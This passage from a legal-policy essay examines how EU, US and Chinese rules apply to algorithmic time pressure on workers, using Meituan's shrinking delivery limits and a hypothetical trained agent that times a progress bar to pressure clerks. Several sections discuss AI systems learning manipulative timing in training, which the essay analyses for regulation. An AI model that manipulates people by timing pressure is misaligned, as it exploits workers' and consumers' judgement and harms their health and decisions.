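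The fall in Meituan's time limits fits the loop. A former manager of a delivery station told Lai that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. But he remembered the changes as company notices, which suggests that managers decided on them, perhaps after looking at data on faster riders. Better routes and more restaurants close to customers could also have shortened deliveries. To show that the loop itself lowered the limits, researchers would need the platform's records and would have to hold distance, traffic and company decisions constant.

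The companies responded to Lai's article almost at once. Ele.me said it would let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In 2021, Meituan explained that it calculated four delivery times and gave riders the longest. One came from its prediction model, and the other three were intended as protection. It later said it would phase out fines for lateness by the end of 2025.

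Using the longest of four times can stop the loop if at least one of them doesn't depend on how fast riders have recently gone. If all four do, they can all fall together. Ending the fines gives riders less reason to hurry. If riders in the example used 96 percent of their time instead of 90, they would take 38.4 minutes and the next limit would rise to 40.4. But riders who are paid per delivery would still have a reason to rush, so ending the fines may not slow them that much.

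### Europe's rule on undue pressure

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 sets the most direct legal limit on this kind of system. Article 12(3) forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or health. Platforms must also evaluate the risks of these systems, including psychosocial risks, and take preventive measures.

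The directive doesn't define "undue". A limit that riders can meet only by breaking traffic laws would be a strong candidate, but a harmless bar that makes people slightly faster would not, at least over a short period. The word "otherwise" suggests that the lawmakers regarded undue pressure as a danger to health in itself, so a court could probably find a breach even if no worker had been hurt.

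Article 12 protects people who have an employment relationship or are legally treated as having one. A rider whose contract says "self-employed" may therefore first have to establish that the platform is their employer. The directive helps by presuming employment where the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise.

Article 7 protects the self-employed as well. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, or to infer that state from other data, whether or not doing so causes harm.

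Other provisions deal with the secrecy that makes hostile timing hard to detect. Platforms must tell workers about their automated systems, including the categories of data and the main parameters that decision-making systems use. They must also consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. In a court case, a judge can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. That could include the record of when the progress bar appeared.

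Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. These were apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with the report by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Germany's upper house had called for one, as Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe in *Employees without Employers*. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*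 (2026).

The delay matters because a directive places duties on governments, so a worker generally can't enforce an unimplemented one directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A courier in Milan can now rely on a national law about undue pressure, while one in Berlin has to base an argument on older German law.

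The directive caps fines for breaches of its rules on data and transparency, which include Article 7, at the upper limit in EU data-protection law, which is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For undue pressure, each country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, dissuasive and proportionate".

### Manipulation and emotions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms, and its bans have been in force since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

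The company doesn't need to have intended the harm. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having designed them. This matters for a regulation agent because its designers choose a reward and leave the timing to training. Philosophers may disagree about whether a program without intentions can manipulate, but a company can't use that disagreement as a defence.

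Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It does not list being tired or upset, so a bar timed for moments of distress could fall outside this ban, though it might still breach the ban on manipulative techniques.

Article 5(1)(f) separately bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't require proof of harm. Under the guidelines, it covers inferences from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics, which include how someone types but not what they write.

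The regulation agent doesn't obviously infer emotions, since it trained on a simulated user that has none. But the ban might well apply if the employer used the same response times to label a clerk "anxious", because response times resemble typing patterns.

This complicates one of the better safeguards against harmful pressure, a separate detector that measures a person's distress and can only cancel the bar. Using an EEG headband for this at work would probably be illegal because, under the guidelines, general stress monitoring doesn't count as a medical or safety reason. On a delivery platform, Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive would probably rule out even a voluntary anxiety rating if an automated system processed it. An off button would avoid the problem.

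The law is stricter here than necessary for a detector that could never increase the pressure. But a simple ban is reasonable, because a regulator would struggle to verify that an employer wasn't also using the readings for something else.

### Countdowns and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Fake countdowns are already illegal in the EU. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely stating that an offer will last for only a very limited time to rush people into a decision. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace that directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and keeps the existing list of banned practices. Kitson reports that the new rules would also tackle fake countdowns.

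The bigger changes concern enforcement and scope. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for large cross-border breaches. Article 10 would ban traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The act would also blacklist certain designs, ten by Euronews's count as cited in Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation.

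This wording could apply even to a shop that makes no false statements. Suppose a sale really does end at midnight, and a trained agent decides which customers see the countdown and when. The countdown is accurate, so a ban on false statements wouldn't cover this, but a ban on operating the interface manipulatively might. The case for applying it would be stronger if the agent had learned to show the countdown just as people were about to compare prices elsewhere.

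It is less clear whether the proposal would protect someone who is merely tired. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. But the proposal refers to circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which seems to describe bereavement better than ordinary tiredness.

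The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force. They would cover only dealings between businesses and consumers, so they could apply to someone who buys a work timer for themselves but not to an employee whose manager installs one.

### Quotas in American warehouses and algorithms in China

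Several US states regulate the work rate. California's AB 701 law has applied to large warehouse employers since January 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. In California, employers must give workers a written description of each quota and of any penalty for missing it. They can't enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety laws. Workers who believe a quota has done this can ask for the last 90 days of data on their own speed.

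A quota under this law is a required speed or amount of work within a set period that workers can be punished for missing. Amazon has disputed whether a shifting target counts. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined the company $5.9 million for failing to give proper written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it evaluated workers against their peers, and it appealed. If that argument succeeded, a company could avoid the law by having an algorithm recalculate the target every day, and workers would know less about their target than if it were fixed.

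Chinese rules deal more directly with the delivery loop. In July 2021, seven government departments issued guidance that food platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and should set moderate requirements and relax delivery time limits appropriately. National provisions on recommendation algorithms have been in force since March 2022. Article 20 requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that govern orders, working time, rewards and penalties. A government campaign that began in November 2024 targeted cuts in delivery times that lead to more accidents and traffic violations.

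Basing the time limit on the average rider helps only up to a point. The limit in the worked example did this and still fell, because the average rider was hurrying. To stop this loop, a rule would have to require a minimum time based on safe travel.

### An employer installs the progress bar

Suppose an Italian company employs 200 clerks to check sums and installs Xu and Zhang's frozen agent on their computers. The bar appears and disappears all day, and the clerks have no button to remove it. The agent receives only response times, and nobody loses pay for being slow.

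| Rule | What is met | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Undue pressure (Platform Work Directive) | An automated system influences workers | The company is probably not a platform, and "undue" is doubtful |
| Manipulation (AI Act) | An AI system changes behaviour, with a hidden timing rule | Manipulative technique, impaired decision and significant harm are all doubtful |
| Emotions at work (AI Act) | It is a workplace | The agent doesn't infer emotions |
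| Digital Fairness Act | An interface creates pressure | It is only a proposal, and clerks are not consumers |
| California quota law, if the clerks were there | Software records work speed | No required speed or penalty, and no warehouse |
| Article 20 of China's provisions, if they were there | An algorithm affects workers | The agent doesn't assign work |

The directive defines a platform as a service that operates at least partly online, is provided at a recipient's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A company whose staff check its own accounts has no such recipient. If it instead ran a website where clients uploaded sums and paid people to check them, it would probably qualify. Even if the clerks and the bar were the same in both cases, only the website's workers would have a specific right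 not to face undue pressure from software.

Employees outside platforms have some protection. The EU's general 1989 directive on health and safety at work requires employers to evaluate risks and adapt work to the individual, in particular to reduce the effects of monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". The company would have to consider how the bar affects its clerks before installing it, and a signed consent form would not remove that duty.

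The AI Act's ban on manipulation is the rule most likely to attract attention, but it would be hard to apply. A clerk who answers before checking a subtraction has arguably made a worse decision because of the bar. It's much less clear that the bar appreciably impaired the clerk's ability to make an informed decision, since the clerk can see it and knows what a correct answer requires. A court might be more receptive to that argument if the company hid the bar's purpose or implied that slow workers would lose their jobs.

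Each participant in the existing trial spent less than half an hour on it, so neither the company nor a clerk could reasonably use it to show whether months of working with the bar are safe or dangerous. A clerk who takes five seconds per sum answers 5,760 sums in eight hours. If the bar appears on half of them, the clerk sees it 2,880 times a day, compared with about 50 times in the coin-toss group's whole session.

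An increase in errors would be fairly easy to prove. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4 to 6 percent, the company would need about 1,900 answers with the bar and 1,900 without it, which one clerk produces in a little over five hours. If the clerk were calculating drug doses, such a rise could also count towards significant harm, because the ban covers harm to people other than the worker.

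Showing harm to health would take far more evidence. Suppose 10 percent of clerks normally take stress-related sick leave in a year, and the bar raises this to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 680 clerks with the bar and 680 without it, but the company has only 200. Under the AI Act, significant harm need only be reasonably likely, so a regulator could also use medical evidence, complaints, results from similar workplaces and the company's own risk assessment.

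Small changes to the installation would alter its legal position more than a better trial would. If the agent used a camera to help infer when clerks were anxious, the company would breach the emotions ban, even without any proof of harm. If a California warehouse made the five-second bar a required speed and punished people for missing it, the bar would become a quota. An off button that didn't affect pay would make it much harder to call the pressure undue. The company could also switch the bar off on randomly chosen days and compare errors and complaints, which would give it and any court better evidence than anyone has now.
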